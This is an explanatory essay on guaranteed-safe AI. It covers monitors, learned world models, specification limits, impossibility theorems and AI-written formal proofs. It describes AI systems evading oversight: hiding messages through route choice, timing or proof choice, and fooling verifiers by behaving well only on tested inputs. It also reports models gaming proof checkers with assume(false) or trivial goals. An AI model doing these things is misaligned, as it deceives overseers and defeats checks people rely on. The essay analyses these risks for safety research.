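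### The unknown that nobody listed

Ammann quotes Dietterich's objection that "Safety in an open world cannot be proved". Dietterich believes a proof would require a perfect account of epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty that comes from not knowing something. In the tank example, whether the level rises in the next minute is a matter of chance. The epistemic uncertainty is about whether that chance is 0.4 or 0.5, and whether a pressure surge can happen at all. A wider range of probabilities allows for both 0.4 and 0.5, but it doesn't account for a surge unless someone has already thought of surges.

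A system may fail to notice when it meets something new. *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (Dietterich, 2025) describes an experiment that shows why. Dietterich and Guyer trained an image network on six of the ten categories in a standard collection, then looked at how it represented pictures from the other four. The network had separated the six familiar categories into clusters. Most of the unfamiliar pictures stayed near the middle, where a detector could pick them out, but many landed inside the familiar clusters. A network learns only the features it needs for its task, and those may not include the ones that distinguish a new object from familiar ones.

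Dietterich concludes that no method can be guaranteed to detect all novelty. He expects networks trained on much broader data to do better, since they may have suitable features for an object they have never seen, such as a one-wheeled electric skateboard. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly states that there is no mathematical guarantee that a trained model will perform as well in use as it did in the laboratory.

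Dietterich still sees a use for verification. For instance, he wants engineers to bound how far a network deviates from a straight line between neighbouring training examples, and to collect more data wherever it deviates too far. But he rejects the idea that a proof can settle whether a system is safe before it is deployed. Following the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, he treats safety as something organisations must keep maintaining against disturbances, including budget cuts and staff reductions as well as new objects on the road.

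### Watching for the moment the model fails

The standard reply, which Dalrymple and colleagues also give, is to use a run-time monitor with a trusted backup. Hatfield-Dodds likes monitors, but says they would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee!" That doesn't hold for a conditional guarantee. "The tank is safe if the level never moves by more than one a minute" is a legitimate theorem, and a monitor can check whether the condition holds.

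How well the monitor can check the model depends on what goes wrong. If the level jumps from 3 to 6 in a minute, which the model rules out, the monitor detects it at once and the backup has time to act. A change in the probabilities is much harder to detect. An efficient statistical test with 5% false-alarm and missed-detection rates needs about 130 minutes of readings, on average, to detect that the chance of a rise is 0.5 and not 0.4. At 0.5, a tank that starts at level 2 shuts down or overflows after 16 minutes on average, so the town would go through about eight such runs before the alarm, and one or two of them would probably end in an overflow.

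Some failures don't show up in the measurements. Dietterich describes a pedestrian who sees a car coming and jumps out of the way. The car has kept the required two metres from everyone, so its monitor detects no violation. To count this as a near miss, the monitor would have to calculate what would have happened if the pedestrian had stood still, which requires its own model.

### Short horizons and a trusted backup

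Dickson suspects that any real guarantees will last only for short periods. Ammann replies that short guarantees can be very useful, and the tank example supports her. Water at level 2 needs at least eight minutes to reach level 10, so the risk is zero for the next seven minutes, whether the chance of a rise is 0.4, 0.5 or 0.9. The engineers could verify the controller for seven minutes at a time and check it again before each renewal.

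But the safe period shrinks as the tank fills. At level 7 it is only two minutes, and eventually the verifier will not renew it. Something else then has to take over, and Ammann recommends black-box simplex, the design used in the braking car example, which has a simple backup controller.

Suppose the backup closes the inlet, which takes a minute. The level may rise by one more during that minute, and after that it can only fall. The design then works as follows:

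1. The engineers work out which levels the backup can recover from. From level 8 the water reaches 9 at most and then falls, so 8 is recoverable. From level 9 it could reach 10, so 9 is not.
2. Each minute, before the neural network acts, a verifier lists every level the tank might reach next.
3. If all of them are recoverable, the network stays in charge for another minute. This is the case at level 7, since the worst that can happen is level 8.
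4. Otherwise the backup takes over immediately. This happens at level 8, where the next level could be 9.

With this design the tank never overflows, and the proof doesn't use the probability of a rise. If the engineers believe it is 0.4 and it is really 0.5, the backup takes over in 25% of runs instead of the 5% they expected. The mistake reduces performance but doesn't make the system less safe.

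This is the best answer to the critics, though part of their case remains. The proof still depends on the level rising by no more than one a minute, and a surge of three at level 7 would fill the tank before anyone could respond. It also depends on a correct gauge. If the gauge reads one too low, the network stays in charge at a true level of 8, the backup starts at 9, and the tank can overflow. The design replaces an assumption about probabilities, which are hard to monitor, with assumptions about physical limits, which engineers often know fairly well.

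The design also needs a fallback, which was already a problem for the power grid. Providing one is often harder for a software agent, because no backup controller can take back a leaked password or an email that someone has read.

### Guarantees when the model is learned

In the examples so far, someone has written the model down, but for many robots nobody can, so researchers train a network to predict what will happen. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) says that the gap between simulation and reality can never fully close, and calls for combining learned models with control theory or formal verification. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* uses exact programs instead of learned models wherever people know the governing law, and warns that running a world model is safe only if it does not misrepresent the world.

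Work published in 2025 and 2026 gives guarantees for learned or unknown dynamics, but each guarantee depends on an assumption about data not yet seen, in place of knowledge of the system.

*Data-Driven Certificate Synthesis* (2025) trains a certificate on recorded runs of a system, without any equations, and gives a "probably approximately correct" bound, such as "with 99% confidence, at most 2% of new runs will violate the certificate". *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis* (2025) extends this to systems that change continuously. The bound applies only if the new runs come from the same source as the recorded ones, so a town that records its tank all summer gets a bound only for similar summers.

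A second group of methods needs no such sampling assumption. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), a survey, describes certificates that hold with certainty for unknown systems. Engineers test the system on a grid of points and rely on a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast its behaviour can change from one point to the next. If a quantity changes by at most 2 per metre and the engineers test every 10 centimetres, no point is more than 5 centimetres from a test, so the quantity differs from a tested value by at most 0.1. The certificate therefore covers the points between tests, provided that the Lipschitz constant is right and the system doesn't change later. For systems whose state the controller can't observe directly, the survey describes a method that uses an estimate of the state and requires a known upper limit on the estimate's error, which the tank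 with the faulty gauge lacked.

Researchers can also verify a controller against the learned network itself. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) did this for a simulated quadcopter with six variables. The computation took about 60 seconds with a learned model and 123 seconds with the original equations. As with the quadcopter proofs in the 2026 competition, a proof with the learned model applies to the aircraft only if someone can bound the difference between the model and the aircraft.

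### Calibrating the error

Several recent methods estimate that difference from data. *Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for controlling robots from camera images alone. One network turns each image into a short list of numbers, and another predicts how those numbers will change when the robot acts. The method uses conformal prediction to estimate how far off the predictions may be. Suppose the researchers sort 99 recorded prediction errors from smallest to largest. If the next error is equally likely to fall anywhere in that order, it has a 5% chance of exceeding the 95th. The controller then plans a path with enough room around it for errors up to the size of the 95th.

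In one simulated task, a robot arm had to move a cube without lifting its gripper above 9 centimetres. The new controller obeyed the limit in 94% of trials. A version that included the limit but made no allowance for prediction errors obeyed it in 25% to 31%, and a planner without the limit always broke it. In another task, two arms moved a rope around an obstacle, and the new controller avoided the obstacle in all 35 trials. But by themselves, 35 successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 8%.

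The formal guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that each new error could just as well have been one of the calibration errors. This assumption is questionable for a planner, which chooses where to go. A planner that exploits its model will head for places where the errors are unusual. Nath and colleagues reduce this danger by keeping every plan inside the region their calibration data cover, and by collecting those data from varied, randomised runs. But an AI system working against its operators would have strong reason to look for cases where the assumption fails.

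The guarantee also requires more calibration data the longer it has to hold. The method divides the permitted chance of failure equally among the steps, so a total chance $\delta$ over $T$ steps requires at least $T/\delta-1$ calibration examples. The controller needs 0.36 seconds for each step, so 10,000 steps take about an hour, and 99% confidence over that hour requires roughly a million examples.

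In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) tested what happens when the world changes after training. They trained a world model on a simulated car and then added a slippery area where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. An existing safety method trains several networks and treats disagreement between them as a warning. As one would expect from Dietterich's experiment, the networks' predictions were wrong inside the slippery area but agreed as closely as they did outside it, and the car crashed.

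Cao and Bansal's own monitor compares each prediction with what the camera shows next, and does not use the networks' confidence. When the car entered the slippery area, the prediction error rose sharply and the safety controller steered the car away from the obstacle. They also tested the method on a real robot arm tipping a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, replaying movements that had originally failed. When the world model received its camera images late, their method rescued twice as many of these attempts as the best rival method.

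This is good evidence for the kind of monitor Ammann has in mind, but the accompanying theorem is much weaker than the results. It limits how often the prediction error exceeds the monitor's margin. With the settings for the tomato task, the error could still exceed that margin in 56% of the steps in a ten-second run, and even this limit holds with a probability of only 75%. Cao and Bansal say plainly that the method gives no formal guarantee of safety.

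They also point out that using the method can violate the theorem's assumption that new runs are exchangeable with the calibration runs. When the monitor intervenes, the robot makes recovery movements, and if the calibration runs contain no such movements, the new run no longer resembles them.

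## Whether safety can be specified, and how much AI risk it would cover

Even with a world model that correctly predicted every consequence of any action, a verifier would still need a specification of which consequences are acceptable. Critics of guaranteed-safe AI doubt that anyone can write one for the worst dangers. Some also argue that a general verifier is mathematically impossible, or that the method would not address most of the risk.

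### Someone else's server

In a 2024 forum debate, a supporter of proof-carrying code expected it to stop working when a requirement depends on every other program the code might contact. A C program can carry a proof that it never writes outside its own memory, or that it never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. An example of a requirement beyond this limit is that the program never send a series of ordinary-looking requests that triggers an unknown flaw in an old MySQL database server somewhere on the internet.

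A perfect world model would contain the server's code, including the flaw, so the verifier could compute how the server would respond. To identify which responses are failures, it would also need a specification of what that particular server should do, since a database that deletes its records on request may be working as its owner wants. Few programs have such a specification.

Restricting the program makes this easier. If it may send only three kinds of request and makes ten requests per session, there are 59,049 possible sessions, few enough to try them all on a copy of the server. With 1,000 kinds of request, there are $10^{30}$. Another option is to verify the server, as in Omohundro's plan for safe infrastructure. The server's makers are in the best position to specify what it should do, but this approach protects only the servers whose owners have verified them.

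### Which DNA is safe

Dalrymple and colleagues gave eight examples in 2024, including an AI system that screens DNA before a machine makes it. The system should reject any sequence that "could be used in the production of pathogens, toxic chemicals" or other harmful substances, and accept beneficial ones. Even with perfect predictions, "could be used" is too broad, because a gene that makes bacteria grow faster could help someone produce either insulin or a toxin.

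Andrew Dickson objected to the idea on more practical grounds. He argued that to predict precisely what a new virus does to people, scientists would have to simulate the virus and an entire human body over several years. He compared this with a leading simulation from 2022, which covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that proving DNA safe for humans would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

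Part of this dispute is a misunderstanding that the advocates' own wording encouraged. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote in 2023 that design systems would release only designs provably safe for humans. Omohundro now says, in the comments under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, that they never meant an automatic test of which sequences are safe. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that an AI can't make the machine produce anything else. Dalrymple and colleagues also mention a narrower early goal, a machine that provably can't make certain pathogens.

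A list of permitted sequences is strict, because the machine refuses every new sequence until the board has examined it. A list of forbidden sequences allows more research but is easier to evade. A forbidden stretch of 1,000 DNA letters has 3,000 variants that differ in one letter and about 4.5 million that differ in two, and some of those would probably work just as well. Customers can also split an order between companies so that none of them sees the whole sequence, as Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* points out. Each company's machine could then meet its specification while the customer assembled something dangerous.

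Nora Ammann proposes a test that would also cover new viruses. A virus can't infect people if none of its proteins can help it enter a human cell. The verifier would therefore model how each protein that the virus's genes code for interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells, using a patch of membrane 100 nanometres in radius. With 10 viral proteins and 3,000 human ones, the test would need 30,000 small simulations but no simulation of a whole body.

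This is much more plausible than simulating a body, but it replaces "harmful" with "able to enter a human cell", so it doesn't cover toxins or crop diseases. Checking one pair at a time could also miss viruses that need a combination of proteins. HIV, for example, normally uses two different human proteins to enter a cell.

The test would also raise false alarms. Ammann acknowledges that it would rule out some helpful gene therapies, many of which use modified viruses to carry genes into cells. Suppose one order in 100,000 is dangerous, and the test catches it but also flags 1% of the harmless orders. People would have to review about 1,000 false alarms for each dangerous order. Transformer reports that today's screening already produces many false alarms, which need expensive human review.

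To refuse fewer sequences, Ammann would build a store of antibodies that neutralise the flagged proteins. She would then refuse only the sequences for which nobody can find an antibody. She says this is too hard for current technology. The remaining disagreement is about whether a test can be broad enough to stop most dangerous sequences and still let medical research continue.

### Harmful advice

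Defenders and critics largely agree about chatbots. Dickson wrote that nobody should expect proof that a chatbot never misinforms, and Ammann accepts that formally specifying safety seems intractable in a domain as open as natural language.

Dalrymple and colleagues had already explained that harmful advice is hard to specify because its effects depend on who follows it and in what circumstances. "Take two tablets" may cure one reader and poison another. A perfect world model would predict both outcomes, but people would still disagree about whether some advice is harmful, such as advice that makes someone richer and lonelier. A developer could instead require that a chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but the verifier would then need a reliable way to extract beliefs from a neural network.

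A simpler substitute might require every sentence to agree with an encyclopaedia. This would catch much ordinary misinformation, but a system that searches for the most persuasive message could meet the requirement with true sentences while leaving out the ones that matter. Dickson gives the example of a genuine photograph shown out of context. The substitute works only until a system optimises against it, which is another example of Goodhart's law.

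Ammann replies that most approaches to AI safety have a gap between what people mean by safety and what they manage to specify. A formal specification at least lets outsiders see what the developer chose. That is a fair reason to write specifications down, but a proof that a chatbot meets a bad specification could give people false confidence.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Some theorists argue that a verifier would fail even with a perfect specification. *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves that, under strict definitions, no system can be safe, trusted and an AGI at once. A system is *safe* if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know". It is *trusted* if people assume that it is safe. It is an *AGI* if it has at least some chance of solving each problem to which a person has a provably correct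 solution.

The simplest version of the proof concerns a system $A$ that always gives an answer, and always the same one. Someone asks it about this program:

```
program G:
    if A(G) == "G always stops":
        loop for ever
    else:
        stop
```

If $A$ answers that $G$ always stops, $G$ runs forever and the answer is false. A safe system therefore never gives that answer, so $G$ does stop. Anyone who trusts $A$ to be safe can conclude from this argument that $G$ stops, but $A$ can't give that answer without making it false. Developers could train a new version of $A$ to handle $G$, but someone could then write a new $G$ about that version.

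The problem remains under a time limit. Panigrahy and Sharan describe a program that an equally short argument proves won't stop within $T$ steps, although $A$ needs almost $T$ steps to establish this. They also prove a version for systems that give probabilities, even if the probabilities may be wrong by as much as 0.25.

In this theorem, "safe" means truthful, whether or not the answers are harmful, so a system that accurately explains how to make nerve gas counts as safe. The theorem shows that a truthful system must sometimes answer "don't know". Verification researchers accepted this long ago when they let their tools reply "unknown". Panigrahy and Sharan note that such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

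*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues more broadly that no verifier of AGI systems can at once be infallible, always reach a verdict and work in a reasonable time. It defines an AGI as a system that can carry out any computation and rewrite itself without restriction. It then applies Rice's theorem of 1953, which extends Turing's result about whether programs stop to other kinds of behaviour. If some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no algorithm can correctly sort all programs into the two groups.

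A verifier can in principle check a fixed, finite system by trying every possibility, though this may take impossibly long. Systems that modify themselves are harder to verify. Suppose a process for rewriting programs turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. Gumbau Mezquita proves that, under some further technical conditions, no algorithm can determine for every program whether a rewrite will preserve its safety status. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate.

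Such arguments keep appearing. In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026), Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues also use the work of Gödel and Turing to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave unpredictably.

The usual reply is that engineers can design systems to be verifiable. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, made this case against an earlier impossibility paper. Rice's theorem concerns arbitrary programs, whereas engineers want to verify particular ones. Similarly, Pythagoras's theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement.

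*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) describes two such designs. Engineers can build a system entirely from parts they have proved safe, using only ways of combining them that preserve safety. Or they can pass each output through a "judge" program, which replaces any output it rejects with a default it accepts. For example, a network's confidence that a picture shows a cat should lie between 0 and 1. A final step can limit the output to that range, so the result always meets the requirement, whatever the network does. Melo and colleagues admit that the main practical difficulty is defining the judge, which brings back the problem of specification.

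A similar design avoids Gumbau Mezquita's theorem about self-modification. A checker lets a new version of the system run only if it comes with a valid proof of safety, and otherwise keeps the old version. No safe version then has an unsafe successor, so the theorem doesn't apply. The system must not be able to rewrite the checker, and it has to give up any improvement it can't prove safe. Gumbau Mezquita notes the same drawback in proof-carrying code, which blocks safe actions whose proofs are too complex.

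He also proves that a system can fool any verifier that examines its behaviour on only finitely many inputs, by behaving well on exactly those inputs. This is a good argument against relying on tests, but it doesn't apply to a verifier that reads the program itself, as in the heater example, where eight checks covered infinitely many histories.

CSER's reply is weakest for an AI agent that writes and runs its own code. CSER suggested that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs, but running new programs is much of what makes a coding agent useful. A gatekeeper could demand a proof for each program. The theorems don't rule out a gatekeeper that rejects every dangerous program, but they show that it would also have to reject some safe ones. They don't establish how many useful programs it would reject, which would largely determine whether anyone used it.

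### Which AI systems the method is meant for

Ammann limits the approach to AI systems within a range of capability. These systems are more than capable enough to substantially help malicious people do large-scale harm, but they cannot discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. The upper limit is presumably there because proofs based on known physics might fail against a system that could exploit unknown physics. A system within the range might manipulate the people it talks to, copy itself to outside computers or improve itself. The goal is to contain such a system and still get useful work from it, without trying to change its aims.

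Several criticisms don't apply to this approach. Hatfield-Dodds objects that model weights are too complex to reason about. Ammann largely agrees, but replies that the guarantees aren't about the weights of large AI models. She also says the approach doesn't promise complete safety, since a proof that the risk is at most 1% counts as a guarantee. However, Tegmark and Omohundro had already made the stronger claim that Dickson attributes to the approach, when they wrote about an AGI that provably never lies or escapes. One commenter who works on guaranteed-safe AI calls it a few layers of Swiss cheese, meaning imperfect protections that work together, and says that "guaranteed" would then be a misnomer.

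The disagreement about competitiveness is more substantial. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software will outperform machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. People would keep using learned systems for those tasks, and someone would still have to deal with the risks of those systems. This is a strong objection to the 2023 proposal to replace neural networks with readable code.

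It is weaker against a gatekeeper, which doesn't restrict how a network finds its answers. But Omohundro goes too far when he says that an AI that accepts only formal problem statements could solve any problem people want solved. People also want tactful letters and good bedtime stories, which they can't define formally.

Hatfield-Dodds also argues that an AI built only as a tool won't remain one. A user could ask it for the best commands to send a robot next, send them, report what happened and ask again. In *Formal Verification is Overrated* he calls the difference between a tool and an agent "a trivial for-loop". Verification could still work if a gatekeeper checked every command before it reached the robot, but whoever writes the loop can leave the gatekeeper out.

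Omohundro takes this danger seriously, and worries that even models small enough to run on a phone could cause harm. He therefore wants the world's infrastructure to be secure against them. He and Hatfield-Dodds agree that verified software is worth having, but disagree about how much of the problem it would solve.

Ammann expects the benefits of many narrow applications to accumulate. The same workflow could produce verified chips, bug-free software, and safer power grids and water supplies. How much this reduces the risk depends on the attack. In Tegmark and Omohundro's bioterrorism example, a single secure step is enough to stop the attack. But if only nine of ten laboratories have secure synthesis machines, the terrorist can use the tenth. Partial protection therefore helps most where every attacker has to pass through the same step.

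Dickson also points out that a buyer may have a valid proof about a machine but no easy way to confirm that the machine they received matches it. The manufacturer may have made a mistake or added a hidden component. Ammann suggests using cryptography to tie each proof to a particular system, and accepts that people would also need hardware they can trust. The problem matters most for rival companies or countries that want to check each other's AI.

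### Only one permitted answer

A system within Ammann's band might try to manipulate people, or send messages to other AI systems, through answers that pass every check. Hiding a message inside something that looks harmless is called steganography. Suppose an AI plans a delivery van's route with ten stops, and the specification requires only that the van visit all of them. The stops can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, so the AI's choice can carry almost 22 bits of information. A year of daily routes could carry roughly 1,000 characters of text.

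Ammann's solution is to require a proof that the answer is the only one that meets the specification. The AI can then either give that answer or decline, so each response conveys at most one bit. A year of daily routes could carry no more than 365 bits, or about 45 characters.

The specification might permit only one route by requiring the shortest. It would also need a rule for ties, because a round trip usually has the same length in both directions. Checking that a route includes ten stops is easy, but proving that no other route is shorter is much harder. With 20 stops there are about $2.4\times10^{18}$ orders to rule out, though good algorithms can avoid listing them all.

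Ammann would accept a weaker limit where uniqueness is too hard to prove. For example, if the specification left 16 acceptable routes, the choice among them could carry at most four bits of information.

The limit has to cover everything that people or other systems can observe. A commenter on Ammann's essay points out that an AI could also send information by varying how long it takes to answer or how much energy it uses. The proof could carry a message too, because most statements have many proofs and the AI could choose among them. It would be safer if only the checker read the proof. The same commenter suggests limiting the total number of bits that people receive from the AI, but admits that nobody knows what number would be safe.

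Uniqueness also doesn't make the answer harmless. If the specification has a gap, the one permitted answer may be dangerous.

Another commenter asks what fraction of economically valuable work people could do under these conditions. That fraction is probably small, at least for now. A bridge design, a treatment plan or a piece of software can be good in many ways, and a specification that permits only one version may exclude better ones. The proposal works best for questions such as whether a mathematical conjecture is true, where people need only one bit from the AI anyway.

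## AI systems that write proofs (2024–2026)

AI systems first became good at writing formal proofs in mathematics, and this skill was central to the 2024 dispute. Tegmark and Omohundro had expected AI to take over the work of finding proofs, which took the seL4 team about 20 person-years. Andrew Dickson agreed that AI would probably help with that. But he thought the hard part was the earlier work of modelling the world and specifying what is safe, and he saw little evidence that AI would transform those tasks.

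He also argued against counting on AGI for help. Experts had already spent something like millions of hours on physics, biology and proof systems. An AGI would by definition only match an expert, so adding many AGIs might not change much. He thought major help would come from superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, if at all, and that by then it would be too late.

### An exact signal

To train a model by trial and error, developers need a way to grade its attempts. If a model finds a correct proof of some statement in 2% of its attempts, there is an 87% chance that at least one of 100 attempts is correct. A proof assistant identifies the correct proofs, so developers can train the model on them without reading any.

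A slightly unreliable grader would be much worse. If it accepted every correct answer and also 1% of the wrong ones, it would accept about two correct answers and one wrong one from those 100 attempts, so a third of the new training data would be wrong.

The checker is just as useful after training. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, calls writing proofs one of the best applications for language models, because the checker rejects nonsense and the model has to try again. Lean also shows what remains to be proved after each step. De Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, argues that this helps an AI far more than a solver that returns only pass or fail. (Leonardo de Moura is Lean's chief architect, so he has an interest in the comparison.)

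In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark uses the word "vericoding" to mean having an AI write both a program and its proof from a person's specification.

### From olympiad problems to programs

According to SoTA Letters, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad by writing proofs in Lean. In 2025, ByteDance's Seed-Prover and a companion geometry program solved five of that year's six problems. On miniF2F, a standard set of formal mathematics problems, the best score rose from 50% in mid-2024 to 99.6% in August 2025.

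These figures come from *A benchmark for vericoding* by Bursuc, Ehrenborg, Tegmark and colleagues (2025), who tested whether the same ability carried over to software. They collected 12,504 formal specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean, and in most cases gave each of nine off-the-shelf models five attempts at each task they tested. In Dafny and Verus, an SMT solver does much of the proof and the model supplies hints, such as invariants, while in Lean the model has to direct the proof itself.

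| Language | Solved by at least one of nine models | Solved by the best single model | Large-number arithmetic, at least one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | 67.5% | 48% |
| Verus (for Rust) | 44% | 31% | 5% |
| Lean | 27% | 18% | 13% |

People usually quote the figures in the first column, but a user with only one model would have got the lower figures in the second. Most solvable tasks also needed fewer than 100 lines of code. Progress was fast, though. On DafnyBench, an older test in which the model is given a program and only has to complete the proof, the best single model's score rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% in 2025.

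In *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, the verification company Galois reported that Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps but still needed an expert to act as its "project manager".

By July 2026, an amateur could use language models to prove properties of a program. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes a programmer who wrote a decompressor in Lean, partly to learn a little of the language. The compression format's documentation gives three sample tables for testing the component that builds lookup tables. Several language models proved four properties of every table the component can build, for instance that each state in the table is reachable from exactly one state of each symbol in use. The proofs took about 20 minutes and used a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription. The models had to rewrite some of the code to make the proofs easier.

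### Whole libraries

Early in 2026 Kim Morrison, who works on Lean, had Claude convert zlib, a widely used compression library, from C to Lean. Claude had no special training in theorem proving. It wrote a readable version, ran the library's existing tests on it, and proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original. The work took about a week and produced 32,000 lines of proof, according to AI Engineer (2026). The theorem covers every compression level, but only data smaller than one gibibyte ($2^{30}$ bytes). De Moura explains that Claude chose the limit because it made the proof succeed.

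The largest project so far, measured by length of proof, came in October. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed in huge numbers of random inputs and check for crashes. The team turned each test into a theorem stating that, for every input under 64 megabytes, the compiled program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) adds that the proofs apply to 239 entry points to the libraries, on a modelled RISC-V processor running a modelled Linux.

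Smith reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) that Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof. That is 900 times the length of the original seL4 proof. The Russian news site OpenNET reports in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) that Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

The theorems are much weaker than seL4's, however, because they rule out crashes but not wrong output. An image library that turned every photograph into a black square could satisfy them. Most desktop computers also don't use RISC-V processors. The security company Zellic has started work on the more common x86 type, and *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what the company believes is the first published proof covering a complete x86 Linux program of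 its kind.

In November, Google DeepMind's agents used over three million lines of Lean to verify the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal, down to individual machine instructions, according to *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026).

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code, according to Xena's mathematics blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Anthropic formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines.

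### A valid proof of the wrong thing

De Moura writes that "a proof cannot be gamed". The theorem can be, though. Here is a compression program that meets the main zlib requirement:

```
compress(data)   = data
decompress(data) = data
```

The round-trip theorem guarantees that decompressing returns the original data, whatever its size. A program that never makes a file smaller can also satisfy the theorem, with a one-line proof. The Lean version of zlib does compress files, and people can be confident of that because it passed zlib's tests.

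Assumptions can also make a specification meaningless. If a theorem covers only lists with fewer than zero elements, every program satisfies it, because no such list exists. The size limit in the zlib theorem is harmless by comparison, but saying that decompression "always" restores the data slightly overstates what Claude proved.

Some omissions show up only when the program runs. *AxDafny* (2026) tested an AI agent on problems from programming contests. The agent produced verified programs for 52 of 100 medium problems, but only 6 of them passed the contest's own tests. Another 44 ran too slowly and 2 used too much memory. The tests recorded no wrong answers among the 52, which is what one would hope for from verified code. The specifications just didn't include a time limit. (The researchers ran the programs in Python, a slow language, so this probably overstates the problem.)

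Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of the solutions that had passed. About 9% had specifications that were too weak, including some written by people, and another 15% had specifications that language models had translated badly from another language. So roughly a quarter of the accepted programs came with a valid proof of something other than what the task's author intended.

Models can also pass the checker without proving what was asked. If a program contains the line `assume(false)`, the checker accepts anything after it, because every statement follows from a false one. Bursuc and colleagues had to screen for this, and for models that replaced the required result with "true".

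The same gap exists in mathematics between a paper and its Lean code. OpenAI's October release included Lean code for 290 of its theorems, but according to Xena, in about 38 of those cases the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. For one conjecture, open since 1960, the code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the main theorem in these cases, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" might assume that it did.

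Even experts can struggle to check that a formal statement means what was intended. The company Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. One blogger had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. Some mistakes are caught because they make the statement impossible to prove. For example, a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that accidentally allows zero is false, since $0^3+0^3=0^3$. A mistake that makes a theorem easier can go unnoticed because the proof still succeeds.

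### Finding out what the user meant

Shuvendu Lahiri of Microsoft Research uses the term "intent gap" for the difference between what a user means and what a program does. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The user may want 1, 2, 3, 4, or may want both 2s removed, leaving 1, 3, 4. A model can write a correct program, with a proof, for either reading, and checking the proof cannot show which one the user meant.

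Lahiri argues that AI should help people write specifications as well as programs. One of his tests for a specification is to make a correct output wrong and check whether the specification rejects it. GPT-4 wrote a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required that everything in the result appear in both lists, and that nothing appear twice. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but for the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, where the correct result is 2, 3, it also accepts an empty list. To fix this, the specification must also require that everything in both lists appear in the result.

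This method depends on someone supplying correct outputs, and ultimately only the user can confirm them. TiCoder, another of Lahiri's projects, therefore generates several candidate programs, finds an input for which their outputs differ, and shows the user a possible output to approve or reject. In a study of 15 professional developers, the share who judged AI-written code correctly rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder.

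That is a large improvement, but the study was small and used short benchmark problems. Lahiri lists seven open problems, including what a specification should look like for a program that reacts to events in no fixed order. TiCoder's question works only because a person can quickly tell whether 2, 3 is the right answer. A user would find it much harder to choose between two ten-year plans for an electricity grid.

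### Bugs underneath the proof

All of this assumes that the checker works. In August 2026 de Moura published a post-mortem on a soundness bug in Lean's kernel, the small program that checks every proof. Such a bug can make Lean accept a proof of a false statement, which matters more now than when people wrote proofs by hand, because training rewards a model for any proof the checker accepts, including one that exploits a flaw.

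Lean guards against kernel bugs by having several independent kernels, written in different programming languages, check the same proofs. Slides from Lean (2026) point out that a disagreement between two kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone. This works unless both have the same bug. Checking can also require powerful hardware. The Xena post reports that its author ran out of memory on the 13 million lines about Fermat's Last Theorem, and could compile them only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

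A verified program also needs unverified software to run. Kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attack on the Lean version of zlib. A Claude agent, which had not been told the code was verified, ran almost 106 million tests and found no memory errors in the Lean code itself.

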